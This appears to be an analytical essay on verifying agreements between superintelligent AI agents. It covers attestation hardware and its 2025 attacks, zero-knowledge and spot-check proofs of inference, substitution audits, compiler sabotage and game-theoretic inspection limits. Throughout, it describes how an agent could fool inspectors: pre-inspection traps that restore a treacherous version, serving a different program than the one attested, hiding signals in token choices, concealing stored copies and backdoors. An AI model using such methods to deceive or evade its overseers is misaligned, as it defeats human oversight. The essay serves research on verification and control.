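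An updateless A gains by keeping its word only if B's decision depended on what A was going to do. If B would have cooperated anyway, or couldn't tell a faithful agent from a treacherous one, A gains nothing by being faithful. So B still has to inspect A well enough to find out whether A will keep its word.

A could also turn the promise into a goal. Bostrom suggests that an agent which is missing out on good deals might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that deters attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge. Once A values the truce for its own sake, it will tend to protect that goal, which benefits B. But B then has to verify that A has the goal, which is difficult to do from a network's weights.

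### Traps set before the inspection

An agent that is about to give itself a new goal has a reason to prepare for the change. Suppose that at 11 a.m. A still wants to conquer B. A sets a timer on another machine to restore its current version at midnight, erases its memory of doing so, and then adopts the goal of keeping the truce. When B inspects A at noon, A is completely sincere about keeping the truce.

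A can set a trap outside its own code. If A learns from what it reads, its earlier self could leave misleading documents where it will find them. A could also promise to keep the truce unless B attacks, after rigging some sensors to report an attack at 11 that night. The program will then go to war with B while doing exactly what B verified.

Examining the program more cleverly cannot reveal such a trap, because the program is the same whether or not there is one. The noon version of A now wants the truce to last and would help B search, but the earlier version could have foreseen this and left no clues. B would learn more from a record of what A did before the inspection. Surprise inspections would give A less time to prepare, though an agent that expects to be inspected someday could set its traps years ahead.

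The two sides can remove some traps by rewording the promise. If A may retaliate only when B admits to an attack, fake sensor readings are harmless, but B can attack and deny it. Sensors that both sides build and guard would be fairer, but guarding everything that A might learn from is much harder.

### Freezing, restarting and inspecting again

The simplest way to keep an inspection current is to stop A from changing. A frozen agent doesn't need a reliable rule for updates, but it falls behind rivals that keep improving. If they become 10% more productive every month, after a year it will be about a third as productive as they are. Freezing the weights also doesn't prevent all change, because an agent that can keep notes can still learn, and a planted note could mislead it.

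A could freeze only the part that controls what the agreement covers, such as the program that can launch its missiles, and go on improving everything else. A would give up much less this way, but it works only if the rest of A can't build more missiles or get around the frozen program.

If A won't accept a fixed rule for its updates, B has to keep inspecting it. The worst time for B if A makes a harmful change is just after an inspection. If B inspects every d hours, needs r hours to examine A and respond, and the change needs h hours to do damage, B is safe only if d + r is less than h. If A would need six months to build a missile factory, monthly inspections would leave B about five months to react. But if A already has the missiles, it might rewrite itself and launch them within minutes, and no practical schedule would be fast enough. B would do better to ensure that any attack includes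 a slow step it can see, for example by requiring both sides to store warheads far from their missiles.

A can also evade regular inspections by changing just after one and changing back before the next. B can counter this by inspecting at random times. If it inspects once an hour on average, a change that has to last three hours has about a 5% chance of going undetected. But that means 8,760 inspections a year. If each costs 1 and the cooperation is worth 1,000 a year, B could afford daily inspections but not hourly ones. Speeding up both agents makes inspections quicker, but it also makes plots quicker unless they involve slow physical work.

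B also can't assume that the property holds because A has passed many checks. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any scheme of limited checks that doesn't arbitrarily reject good evidence, some sequence of changes passes every check while the property fails throughout. A may never find such a sequence by accident, but a superintelligent A could look for one.

### Staying the same for a very long time

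If an agent wants to stay the same, it can probably do so for far longer than any human institution has. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could preserve complex values digitally and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Software doesn't age, and computers can store many copies of it in different places and correct errors in them.

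Error correction can make lasting accidental changes to a program extremely rare, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose A's program takes up 10 trillion bits, each stored bit has a one in a billion chance of flipping on any given day, and a nightly majority vote among copies of the program corrects the errors. An error would get past the vote about once every 90 years with three copies, and about once every 8 billion billion years with seven, if the copies fail independently.

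Formation Research, an organisation that studies how harmful states of affairs could become permanent, accepts the argument and worries that a digital dictator might not change at all. Even North Korea's regime has changed somewhat with each new leader, because the leaders differed in personality, health and competence. Formation Research suggests making such digital systems less stable by, for example, adding random noise to their weights, limiting their lifespans and restarting them regularly. It acknowledges that built-in restarts would fail against an agent that can modify its own architecture, and limits its proposals to roughly human-level systems.

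B might be able to keep A stable by restarting it. If A returned every midnight to the version B inspected, B would only have to worry about how much A could change in a day. A would lose whatever it had learned since the inspection, unless B checked the lessons and let A keep them.

Error correction preserves A's program, but that does not always preserve its goals. If A keeps its goals in a separate file, copying the file may be enough. If they are spread throughout a network that continues to learn, A has to stop learning or find a way to learn without changing them. Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme option of forbidding all reasoning that might cause values to drift, even if that halts progress in philosophy.

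The long-term stability argument also assumes that the agent wants to be stable. If A could keep a promise for a million years, it could keep a secret plan for just as long. And if A holds all seven copies of its program, it can change them all at once. B could hold some of the copies, and the two could agree that no machine covered by the truce will run a new version unless both approve it. That would let them correct mistakes together, but either could also refuse a change and keep the other bound to a bad agreement indefinitely.

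## Making sure the inspected program is the one that acts

B could inspect a program, find that it keeps the truce and has a sound rule for every later update, and still lose because that program never controlled A's machines. Presenting one program for inspection while running another is called substitution.

Suppose A sends B an honest program, P, and claims to be running it on a distant machine. B can send the machine questions and read the answers. But the machine could be running a larger program that passes B's questions to P and sends back P's answers, then ignores P when an important decision comes. Until then, B would receive exactly the messages that an honest machine would have sent, so however intelligent B is, it couldn't tell from the messages alone whether P controls the machine's actions.

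B therefore needs evidence that the treacherous machine can't produce just by running P. A chip might hold a secret key and use it to sign only true statements about what it is running. If B knows how fast the machine is, B might demand answers so quickly that the machine has no time to run anything else. B could also physically inspect the machine. All three methods rely on physical facts about A's hardware.

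### Remote attestation

Many server chips can isolate a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment. As Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains, this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. The chip can also sign a report about the program inside. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a version that also covers the program's output:

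1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret and issues a certificate for the signing key that the chip derives from it.
2. When A's program starts, the chip computes a hash of the program, called a measurement.
3. The program processes B's input and computes a hash of the input and output together.
4. The chip signs a report that contains both hashes.
5. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks that the measurement matches the program it inspected.

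B should include a new random number in its input so that A can't reuse an old report. For large AI models, the protection must also cover the graphics processors that do most of the computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between the processors and releases the keys only after the reports pass inspection.

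Checking a report takes a few hundredths of a second at most. That would make attestation the cheapest way to rule out substitution, but B has to trust several parties:

- The manufacturer knows the signing keys, or the secrets behind them, and could sign a false report.
- The authors of the chip's built-in software could leave a flaw that exposes the keys.
- Anyone who can open the machine could tamper with it.
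- If B lets somebody else check the report, that checker could lie. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which sets out a general design for attestation systems, treats the party that checks the evidence and the party that relies on the result as separate roles.

A company that rents computers can usually accept this, because the chipmaker has little reason to help a cloud provider cheat. Two superintelligent agents may have no neutral chipmaker, and A may make its own chips. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) warns that even with an honest manufacturer, states that know a processor's detailed design might forge reports that ordinary attackers couldn't. A superintelligent agent could probably do at least as well.

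### The attacks of 2025

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, demonstrated in 2025, that shows how much security depends on who has physical access to a server. The attacker places a device between the server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but the same data in the same place always looks the same once encrypted, and these repetitions can reveal secrets. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts.

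Researchers extracted signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted. With these keys, they could sign reports about programs running without protection. They could also present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, a substitution that attestation is supposed to rule out.

Intel and AMD both responded, in *TEE.fail* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that their products aren't meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the encryption in existing chips. Physical access isn't always necessary, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret from one generation of AMD server chips.

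The weakness comes from a design choice, and better chips could remove it. Intel's older consumer chips used encryption that changed with every write, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that kind of encryption to protect as much as a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) thinks waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic, and proposes checking who guards the machine instead. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of every chip in its buildings. B then checks that the number in the attestation report matches a certificate from an organisation it trusts. The check adds about 5 milliseconds and stops an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre.

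Intel has proposed a similar system for its own chips, and AMD lets registered cloud companies sign reports with keys that identify them. An earlier design uses a separate security chip, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per check and may have flaws of its own.

All these defences assume that the organisation guarding the machine is honest, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access the organisation's own machines. If A guards its own machines, a certificate from A gives B no assurance. The two agents could keep the relevant machines in a building they guard jointly, but each would then have to believe that the other couldn't tamper with a chip unnoticed. Whether a superintelligent attacker could do so is an unanswered question of physics and engineering. Even for treaties between people, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that trusted hardware on AI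 chips still needs research and development.

### Proving which model produced an answer

B can avoid relying on A's hardware if A proves the calculation itself. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) distinguishes this approach, which proves properties of the computation, from attestation, which proves properties of the platform. A first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a short fingerprint that prevents A from changing them later. A then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each answer, showing that the committed model produces that answer from that input.

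*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. A rewrites the network's calculation as equations between whole numbers. Most of the calculation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is a sum, so A can prove it is correct with the method of random questions described earlier for sums over many messages. For steps that don't reduce to multiplication and addition, A proves that every input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs.

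Such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds to check, but much longer to produce. Xia and colleagues measured one proof system on a language model with 7 billion weights. For a text of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words, proving a single layer took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as running the layer. For 2,048 tokens, it took 249 times as long as running the layer, or about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. The overhead is greater for training. Proving one step of a light form of further training took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself.

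Proving times vary greatly between systems and may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a commercial prover, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one graphics processor. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would take less than 40 seconds.

Even an overhead of 341 times might be practical if few decisions need a proof. If A makes a million decisions a day and 10 of them concern weapons, proving those 10 would increase its total computation by about 0.3%. A gate like the one in Proof-Carrying Contracts could block any launch order that arrives without a proof that the agreed model issued it.

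Agent A could still cheat by making up the reports it gives the agreed model. Suppose the model orders an attack in response to 1% of the reports it might receive. If A made up 100 different reports, it would have about a 63% chance of getting an order to attack, along with a valid proof that the model gave that order. The agents would therefore also have to agree on where the model's inputs and random numbers come from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that trusted computing can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but can't show that the report was right.

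B also has to check that the proof establishes what it is supposed to. In a modified version of the software that Xia and colleagues tested, nothing tied the proof to the values of the weights, so the proof still passed after someone changed the weights.

### Checking a small part of the calculation

Instead of proving every step, A could let B check a few at random. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose the following procedure:

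1. A commits to the model's weights in advance. After producing an answer, it also commits to every intermediate value in the calculation.
2. B picks one of the network's output values at random. A reveals that value, the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
3. B recalculates the output value and checks that it matches.
4. B picks one of the values from the previous layer and does the same again, continuing until it reaches the original input.

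B has to follow a whole path because two models that give different answers may differ noticeably only in their later layers. If B checked single values at random, it would often pick one from an early layer and see nothing wrong. Following a path also ties the answer to the input, which A can't change.

This cuts the time needed to produce the evidence from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments with image classifiers and the language model Llama 2, several natural ways of faking the intermediate values failed. However, the mathematical argument covers only a server that runs a different model and reports the values that model produced, while a rival could invent any values. Anchuri and colleagues say that for language models, subtler tampering could make the chance of detection very low, and they leave full security as an open problem. Each use of the method also reveals part of the model.

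They argue that a small chance of detection is often enough for commercial services. If each check has a 1% chance of exposing a company that cheats on every request, 500 checks will expose it more than 99% of the time. A small chance of detection doesn't help B much if A intends to cheat only once.

Another of their protocols might suit two rivals better. Two servers run the same calculation, and if they disagree, a weak referee finds the first step where they differ by repeatedly halving the range of steps it could be in. For a calculation with a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds, after which the referee only has to compute one step. The referee will get the right answer if at least one server is honest. A and B could be the two servers, and a simple program that controls the weapons could be the referee. If A lied about what the agreed model had decided, B would have good reason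 to object.

### Running the model again

If B has A's weights, it can also rerun the model and compare the results. But computers round numbers, so small differences in the order of the calculations can change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a test in which the same model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

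A language model normally picks each token partly at random. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, both sides use the same random numbers, and more than 98% of tokens then match exactly. When a token doesn't match, B measures how close the model came to choosing A's token. Rounding errors alone cause only near misses, while a different model sometimes produces tokens that rounding can't explain. With 300 tokens, this test almost perfectly distinguishes a model from a compressed version that stores each weight in only 4 bits.

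A second version needs only 2 tokens for the same job. A sends B a compressed fingerprint of the network's activations, and B compares it with its own. But this shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A could write the text by some other means, feed it through the agreed model and send a matching fingerprint.

Sharing random numbers closes most of that gap. If A can still choose freely between two tokens about once in every 50, it could hide roughly 20 bits in a text of 1,000 tokens. That is little for coordinating a conspiracy, but it might be enough to tell a hidden copy of A when to act.

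### What customers can detect from outside

Companies that sell access to AI models already have a reason to serve a cheaper model than the one customers pay for. Attempts to detect this show how little B could learn from A's answers alone.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to detect whether a provider has substituted a different model. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did about as well as guessing when they tried to tell four models from their compressed versions. Asking a model what it was rarely revealed its size or whether it had been compressed. Statistical comparisons worked better for some models, but lost their power to detect substitution when the provider mixed answers from the real model with answers from a substitute. A provider could also recognise the questions that auditors tend to ask and use the real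 model only for those.

More recent audits are much better. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to produce, after allowing for harmless differences in how providers run it. The researchers tested the method on answers from real commercial services, in 16 combinations of models and settings. When a provider substituted another model in 10% of its answers, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. The method wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time, and the requests for an audit cost less than $0.16.

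It did worst on the closest substitute, the previous version of the same model, which is the same size. With one provider's version of that model and long answers, it almost never detected the substitution, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. A later version of an agent, with one intention changed, might be even harder to distinguish from the earlier one.

Rare substitution is a bigger problem for B. If A lets another program make one decision in 10,000, and B examines 200 decisions at random, B has only about a 2% chance of seeing any that the other program made.

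### Tools that deceive the inspector

All these checks assume that B's own tools work. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the programmer Ken Thompson showed how somebody could sabotage a tool without leaving any trace in its source code. His example was a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a chip can carry out:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
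2. The attacker changes it again so that whenever it translates a compiler's source code, it adds both of these changes to the result.
3. The attacker translates this source code once, keeps the finished compiler, and deletes the changes from the source.

The source code is now clean, but compiling it with the sabotaged compiler produces another sabotaged compiler, so even a careful reading of the source code won't reveal the sabotage. In the same way, B could read every line of its proof checker's source code and still have a checker that accepts false proofs from A.

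David A. Wheeler later developed a remedy that uses a second, independent compiler. B translates the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean and always gives the same output for the same source, the final version should match it bit for bit. A sabotaged compiler would pass only if the second compiler contained matching sabotage.

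The same worry applies to the chips that run the compiler and the microscopes that B uses to examine the chips. B can't check everything with tools it has already checked, because its first check has to use an unchecked tool. But a rival like B can build its own tools, unlike ordinary computer users, who mostly buy from the same few suppliers. B then only has to worry about whatever A sold it, designed for it or secretly compromised.

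### Hidden copies and undeclared hardware

Even if attestation works perfectly, B learns only that a particular machine is running P, and nothing about A's other machines. P could negotiate sincerely on the attested machine while another copy of A, which made no promises, prepares an attack from a machine B doesn't know about.

A could even do secret work on machines it has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to exaggerate how much computing a declared job needs. If A claims to have run a job three times but ran it only twice, a third of the claimed computing time is free for something else. B can rerun some of the jobs and measure how heavily the chips are being used, but it first has to know where the chips are.

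Somebody also has to watch what A does with its results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a device on a chip can't determine whether someone will use a search for software flaws to fix them or exploit them. It suggests combining such devices with inspections, intelligence gathering and whistleblower rewards. Such rewards may not work on an agent whose copies all want the same thing.

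B could also try to use up A's spare computing power so that A can't run a second program. If B knows that A has 100 units of computing power and the agreed program uses 60, B could demand solutions to puzzles that take the other 40 to solve but are easy to check. But A could still run other programs if it had a faster way to solve the puzzles or machines it hadn't declared. An honest A would also have no spare capacity to respond to an emergency, so it would be unlikely to accept this arrangement for long.

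Stored copies are even harder to rule out than running ones. The 10-trillion-bit program in the earlier example would fit on a single drive, which needs no power until someone uses it. Suppose A hides copies at random and B searches 99% of the possible places. B has a 99% chance of finding a single copy. If A hides 100, B will almost certainly find some and learn that A cheated, but has a 63% chance of missing at least one.

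A can't solve this by proving that it has deleted everything, because a dishonest A could make a secret copy first and then provide the same evidence of deletion as an honest one. It is possible to prove the destruction of data that exists only as an unknown quantum state, since nobody can copy such a state. But an agent's program is ordinary data that A has been able to copy from the time it was built.

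B may not need every copy to be destroyed. A copy on a drive can do nothing without computers to run it, and little without factories, money or weapons. These resources are harder to hide than data, and A can hand them over to somebody else.

### Building a new agent together

Tim Freeman proposed a way for A to show B what program it is running without requiring B to trust any existing machine. A agrees to be replaced by a new machine, and both agents watch its construction to see which program goes into it. A then gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down.

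In 2009, Wei Dai suggested that B could do the same, with a single new agent replacing them both:

1. A and B negotiate until they agree on a program for the new agent.
2. They build it together, each monitoring the whole process.
3. Both hand over their resources and shut down.

Dai conjectured that this would allow exactly the same cooperation as letting the agents know each other's source code. Agents that knew each other's code would probably adopt the same decision procedure anyway, and would then effectively be one agent running on several machines.

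Each agent might be tempted to wait for the other to hand over its resources and then keep its own. The new agent's program can remove much of this temptation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used above, the program could cooperate on behalf of both agents if both have handed over control, and defect on behalf of one if only that one has. If A hands over control and B doesn't, B gets at most 0 instead of 2. If B fails to join, the program could also do whatever A would have done, so that A loses nothing by going first.

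Under this proposal, B no longer has to find out what is hidden in A's weights, because A's old network won't control anything. A also doesn't have to prove that it has deleted itself, since any copy it kept would have no resources. The agents would also have the common enforcer they lacked at the start. They would still have to agree on what the new agent should do, and A's threat to walk away would be as useful in that negotiation as in any other.

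The most obvious problem is that A might hand over only part of what it owns, keeping factories that B doesn't know about. A small hidden reserve may not matter if the new agent can defend itself against it. But it matters a great deal if a single hidden weapon could destroy the new agent, or if A's most valuable resource is knowledge, which A would still have after handing it over.

Either side could also sabotage the construction, for example by supplying a rigged compiler or a chip with a hidden function. One precaution against sabotage by A is to build ten identical machines and let B choose nine at random to take apart. If A rigged one machine, there is only a 10% chance that B leaves it intact, and if A rigged several, B will take apart at least one of them. This works only if B can recognise the sabotage.

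If A understands chips and neural networks much better than B does, B could watch every step of the new agent's construction and still miss a dangerous one, just as a person could watch a surgeon operate without noticing a mistake. B could insist on a design simple enough for B to check, but the new agent might then be much less capable than A, which would give A a good reason to refuse.

Less drastically, the agents could jointly build a machine that controls only their weapons, while both agents continue to exist. A simple program might be good enough for that, so the difference in skill would matter less. But as with freezing only A's launch program, this works only if neither agent can build other weapons.

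## How accurate inspection must be, and what it gives away

Every method described so far leaves A some way to cheat, so two superintelligent agents would have to rely on imperfect inspections. For a small deal, even a poor inspection may be good enough.

### How often a defector can pass

Suppose B inspects A and cooperates only if A passes. An honest A always passes, and a defector passes with probability q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used above, A earns 2 if it is honest. If it defects, it earns 3 when it passes and 0 when it fails, which averages 3q. A therefore has no reason to defect as long as q is at most 2/3, so even an inspection that misses most defectors can deter defection.

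If a successful betrayal is worth 100 instead of 3, the limit on q falls to 2%. The best tool in the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues missed the hidden behaviour 42% of the time. An inspection that missed defectors that often would be good enough for the ordinary deal but not for this one. Five independent inspections of that quality would be enough, since a defector would pass all five only 1.3% of the time. But whatever hides A's plan from one inspection will probably hide it from the others too. Collateral might help more. If A lost a deposit of 100 whenever it failed an inspection, q could be as high as 51%.

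Wrongly failing honest agents also weakens deterrence. If an honest A passes only half the time, honesty earns it 1 on average, and q must be at most 1/3 to deter defection. A harsher inspection therefore helps only if it reduces a defector's chance of passing by a larger proportion than an honest agent's.

B also has to decide whether a pass is good enough evidence to act on. Suppose 10% of agents will defect however good the inspection is. B loses 1,000 if it is betrayed, gains 2 from cooperation, and gets nothing if it refuses to deal. If a defector passes inspection with probability q, then per agent inspected B gains an average of 1.8 from the honest ones and loses 100q to the defectors, so q must be at most 1.8%. If half of all agents were defectors, the limit would be 0.2%. If only one in 1,000 were, B could cooperate with everyone without inspecting and still gain on average.

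An inspection that deters nearly everyone gives B a reason to skip it. Suppose a perfect inspection costs B 0.1, and A can't tell in advance whether B will inspect. B would save 0.1 by trusting A if A were always honest, but A would defect if B always trusted it. With the standard payoffs, in the only equilibrium B inspects a third of the time, A defects 10% of the time, and B averages 1.7. B would get 1.9 if it could commit to inspecting every time and A could verify that commitment, so the verifier may need to make a credible commitment too.

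### Deviations that leave no trace

How small q can be depends on what B can see. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program only a belief about its opponent's code. In their model, an agent has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that looks identical to the other side but takes whatever action the agent prefers.

They prove that if both agents have undetectable deviations, reading programs achieves nothing. Any equilibrium in which neither agent picks its program at random leads to an outcome that was already an equilibrium of the original game. The proof is short:

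1. Suppose A's and B's programs form an equilibrium, and B's program takes some action, such as cooperating.
2. A has a best reply to that action in the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. By assumption, A also has a program that makes this reply and looks the same to B as its current one.
3. If A switches to that program, B's program receives the same input as before and therefore does the same thing.
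4. A would gain by switching unless its current program already made the best reply. Nobody can gain by switching in an equilibrium, so it must have done.
5. The same is true of B. Each action is therefore the best reply to the other, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both defect.

If B can only test A's program from outside, A has many such deviations available, because it can change what the program does on any input that B doesn't test. A cryptographic backdoor is nearly such a deviation even when B has the weights. More intelligence doesn't help B if the original and altered programs are identical in everything B can observe, though it might help B find a way to observe more.

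The proof requires a treacherous twin only for the program that A submits. B can therefore still cooperate with programs that have no such twin, for example because they are short enough for B to read in full. This gives A another reason to act through a simple program.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated cases between the two extremes, using their library of eight programs. Each program received a signal based on either how its opponent behaves or how the opponent's code is written. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Each program also had a level of caution, which is the probability it must assign to its opponent deserving cooperation before it cooperates.

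At a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became possible once transparency reached 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code. More cautious programs needed more transparency. At a caution of 0.8, with signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. At a caution of 1, only full transparency was enough.

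The low thresholds are encouraging, but they come from eight programs that nobody wrote to resemble one another. A treacherous A would choose its program for how it looks to B. DUPOC also loses its guarantee against exploitation here, because its actual opponent may not be one of the cooperative programs it considers. The thresholds also assume particular outcomes for the unsettled pairings between programs. With the opposite outcomes, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

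Caution should depend on the stakes. If B would lose 1,000 from betrayal and gain 2 from cooperation, it has to be about 99.8% sure that A will cooperate before cooperating itself. In this model, that probably requires almost full transparency.

### Cooperating with a similar agent

An agent might need to know very little about another beyond how similar the two are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that receive only one number, which measures how differently the two programs make the decision at hand. Each program cooperates if the number is no higher than its own threshold. In the paper's simplest example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

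If both thresholds are 1, the number is never too high, and both programs always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, which makes A defect 20% of the time and B 10% of the time. With the payoffs used here, A gets 1.9 on average instead of 2. Lowering the threshold further reduces A's payoff further, so A does best by keeping its threshold at 1.

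Even with full transparency, A and B may each insist on a different deal, and this approach helps with that problem too. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the measure of difference meets a few natural conditions, the best equilibrium gives both agents the same payoff. Roughly, this is because an agent that was getting less could submit a copy of the other's program.

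Learning to cooperate in this way is harder. In 26 runs of a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, neural networks that only learned to respond to each other ended up defecting. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs.

All of this assumes that A can't become more treacherous without increasing the measured difference. If A can, it has an undetectable deviation, and the theorem above applies.

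An agent using evidential decision theory also treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Suppose A thinks that if it defects, B will do the same with probability b. Defecting is then worth 3(1 − b) to A on average, which is less than 2 if b is more than 1/3. Under causal decision theory, A should defect however similar B is, because A's choice doesn't cause B's.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models respond to a similarity score. Without a score, all but the oldest model defected almost every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. One model defected at every score, and another cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%.

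The researchers told five of the models that the score was based on random die rolls or coin tosses, and only two recognised that it was meaningless. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the random score was 100%. A deceiver could exploit such models by making up a number. A superintelligent agent would presumably ask for better evidence, but B would still have to inspect A to check that A really is similar.

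### What an inspection gives away

An inspection accurate enough to satisfy B may reveal things that A would rather keep secret. In the example of the two states dividing $100, a war is worth $30 on average to each. If B reads in A's code that A would accept $31, B has no reason to offer more. The code might also reveal A's plans, or a flaw that B could use to disable A.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal in which one state might secretly arm and the other can monitor it. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal. They argue that this tension is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

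A simplified version shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose an inspection catches a defector with probability m. What B learns from the inspection makes a surprise attack worth 4m to B, while keeping the deal is worth 2. With the standard payoffs, m must be at least 1/3 to deter A and at most 1/2 to keep B from attacking, so a deal is possible. If a successful betrayal would earn A 100, m must be at least 98% to deter A, so no inspection can meet both requirements.

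Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing useful in a war, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. So the temptation to cheat isn't enough to explain why states fail to agree.

Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Iraq did this because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept broad arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

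The conflict between accurate inspection and secrecy depends partly on what else inspectors would see. They can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning it into weapons they might have to search many military bases. Inspecting a neural network may be more like searching the bases, since A's promises, plans and weaknesses could all be in the same weights. Inspecting a separate program that controls only what the deal covers would reveal much less.

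*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. Better analysis would make it easier to spot an undeclared run, but it would also reveal more about a laboratory's methods from the same records. The laboratory would have to worry about what a rival could infer from the data today, and years later if the rival kept it. So a more intelligent verifier doesn't necessarily make agreement easier, because the inspected party may show it less.

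The two sides may also disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable. Daley gives the example of the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

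### Revealing secrets only to a safe partner

A could agree to reveal its secrets only if B can't exploit them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war. B offers A a share of some territory without knowing whether A's army is strong or weak. A also has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Suppose B would gain 2 from a surprise attack on that point and lose 3 from an attack on the other place. B won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.5 on average.

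If A's army is strong, A would like B to know it. But inspectors assessing the army would also discover A's weak point, and B would then attack it. So A refuses the inspection. If B thinks A is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong A goes to war.

Conditional disclosure solves this by having each side submit a program that decides what that side reveals and how it acts. A's program reveals everything if B's program will make a fair offer and not exploit the weak point. If B submits anything else, A's program punishes B as best it can and reveals nothing, because B could use A's secrets to escape the punishment.

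DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs like these can reach any feasible outcome in which each agent does at least as well as it would if the others punished it without revealing their secrets to it. That includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent could do better without another doing worse. To stop each program from waiting for the other to reveal its secrets first, they build on Oesterheld's method, in which a program usually simulates its opponent but occasionally acts without simulating it.

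The result assumes that A can't lie about what it reveals and that each side can rely on the other's program. B can't forget where A's weak point is, so its promise has to last as long as the weak point does. If B might later escape its commitment, A would be safer never revealing the location.

### Proving one fact and nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would let A do that. People have worked on physical versions for nuclear disarmament, where an inspector needs to know that a warhead is real but mustn't learn its design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number:

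1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair, and uses a different number for each pair.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that they match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets. If the totals match, so do the bags.

Bob learns almost nothing about how many marbles were in the bags, because he doesn't know how many were already in the last two buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, Bob would have had a 90% chance of finding it.

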